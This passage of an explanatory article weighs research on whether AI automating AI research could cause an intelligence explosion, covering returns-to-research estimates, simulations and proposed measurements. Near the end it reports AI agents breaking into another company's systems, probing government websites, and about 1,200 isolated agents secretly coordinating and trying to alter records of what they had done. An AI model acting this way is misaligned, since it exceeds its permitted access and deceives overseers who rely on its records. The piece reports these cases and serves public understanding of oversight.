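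With a return of 1, research takes twice the effort to continue at the same pace once efficiency has doubled. To maintain that pace, the 4.5-point gain that comes with the doubling must at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15%.

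The actual gain seems to have been below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. At the threshold, research effort would have risen nearly 12-fold over those 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high.

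Staff are also only one input to research. If they account for a third of its cost, making them four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is about 3% per point.

The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and a higher return to research would lower the required gain.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required rise in research effort per index point |
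|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even a 9% gain would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably below the threshold but getting stronger. The October polls fit that view. The 12-fold gain that staff reported was double what they had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. Taken literally, the 12-fold figure would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. That limit falls to 1.5 points if staff account for a third of research costs.

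Crossing the threshold might produce only a brief acceleration, because AI may quickly improve the parts of model training where results are easy to check until the other parts become the bottleneck. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting much better at programming and mathematics while work with slow or ambiguous results, including much of the economy, hardly speeds up.

### Would recent trends eventually run away?

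In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI asks whether progress would eventually run away if recent trends in AI continued with a fixed number of people and computers. That could happen even if the loop is below the threshold today, so the paper doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues.

AI progress in this model consists of efficiency gains, which let the same computers do more research on tasks AI can already do, and capability gains, which increase the share of tasks AI can do. Each has its own return to research, and both returns must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

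Efficiency barely passes the test for a self-sustaining loop. Tadepalli estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. Long tasks are rare enough in METR's test set that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures imply that software progress alone cuts the human share of research by more than two-thirds a year. That raises the human limit on research capacity about 20-fold, compared with 2.4-fold growth in staff, and the resulting return is 3.45.

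The high capability return depends on assumptions that are hard to check. METR's 96 tasks may not represent AI research, and long tasks may be more common in real research than in the test set. The return falls to about 1.4 if long tasks become rare at the slowest rate Tadepalli considers, or if research tasks can't replace one another at all. If both are true, it falls to 0.5.

Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Progress ran away in none of the fifth of cases where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

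In the model, returns stay constant forever and improvements affect research immediately, so running away means reaching infinity at a finite date. The model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could cause one.

### The case for preparing for an explosion

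*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. They think the evidence is preliminary but strong enough that governments should prepare.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of AI research. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million). They assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. They argue that this workforce would develop better or cheaper AI, which would enlarge the workforce again.

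Four things could slow the loop down:

- **Diminishing returns.** Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which are high enough for acceleration but may be inflated by the rapid growth of computing power in the same years.
- **Computing power and data.** The limited evidence suggests that software alone can't sustain an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028.
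- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** Fast enough automation could overcome these, but there is little evidence on which tasks will remain.
- **Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more.

If none of these got in the way and AI did all the research, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76% as long as the one before.

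The calculation uses an average *λ* of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with duplicated effort, which normally keeps *λ* at 1 or below. If *λ* is 0.75 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two and a half years. That would still be extraordinarily fast, but the timetable depends on *λ* as well as *r*.

Chan and colleagues also extrapolate METR's recent trend, in which the time horizon doubles about every three months. By mid-2028, it would be long enough to cover AI research projects lasting several months, though they call such extrapolations tentative. Even then, AI would fail at about half of the projects of that length.

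### Who sets the direction?

The loop is not self-directing yet, since people still set the research priorities, as OpenAI says in its September post. METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. Globaia reports that METR also found AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see "signs of life".

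AI can already make some smaller research decisions. When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by AI, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing the next step in a project is a much narrower decision than choosing which projects to pursue. But if people routinely accept AI's suggestions for each step, they could gradually lose influence over the direction of the research without deciding to.

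People have also stopped the work when they wanted to. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after disclosing that agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

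These pauses are good evidence that people can still interrupt the loop, at least when they notice a problem, but weaker evidence about who directs the research between pauses. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled by October despite the pauses.

About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter records of what they had done. Nobody had told them to do this, but it wasn't self-directing progress, because they weren't choosing research to improve their own successors.

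An AI system that fully directed its own improvement might still have to wait for more chips. The Decoder describes Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, in which computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress.

### What would reveal a loop above the threshold?

Progress can double in speed while the loop stays below the threshold. Suppose algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, and *λ* is 0.75. A new AI tool then raises research effort enough to double the pace of progress, but the tool never improves. After a year the pace is only 1.3 times the original, and after two years 1.1 times, because research has become harder more quickly than usual. Someone who measured progress just after the tool arrived would see the pace double, even though there was no lasting feedback.

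More computing power can create the same impression. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an apparent jump may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that can't continue. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic, but computing power could still have been growing. A self-sustaining loop has to keep accelerating without any growth in computers or staff.

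No AI company is likely to freeze both just to find out, so researchers have to measure the parts of the loop separately. The most useful measurements would be:

- **The gain from a better model.** A company could randomly assign research teams an older or a newer model and compare their progress. This would measure the number that Cunningham and colleagues know least about.
- **Efficiency at a fixed level of performance.** Estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper to run differ about tenfold, and Tadepalli finds that settling this would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress runs away.
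- **Spending on people, experiments and AI research agents.** These shares show how fast research inputs are growing and how much of the work depends on AI.
- **The value of more computers compared with more researchers.** Managers could estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If only the last option helps much, computing power is a bottleneck.

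*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also proposes tracking how researchers spend their time. Epoch AI suggests a shared list of AI research tasks, so that different companies' figures would be comparable. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that the evidence currently comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary" disclosures by companies.

A forecaster would also need to know how long each improvement takes to speed up later research, because even a loop above the threshold won't produce a singularity unless that delay keeps shrinking towards zero. No published measure of AI research tracks this delay.
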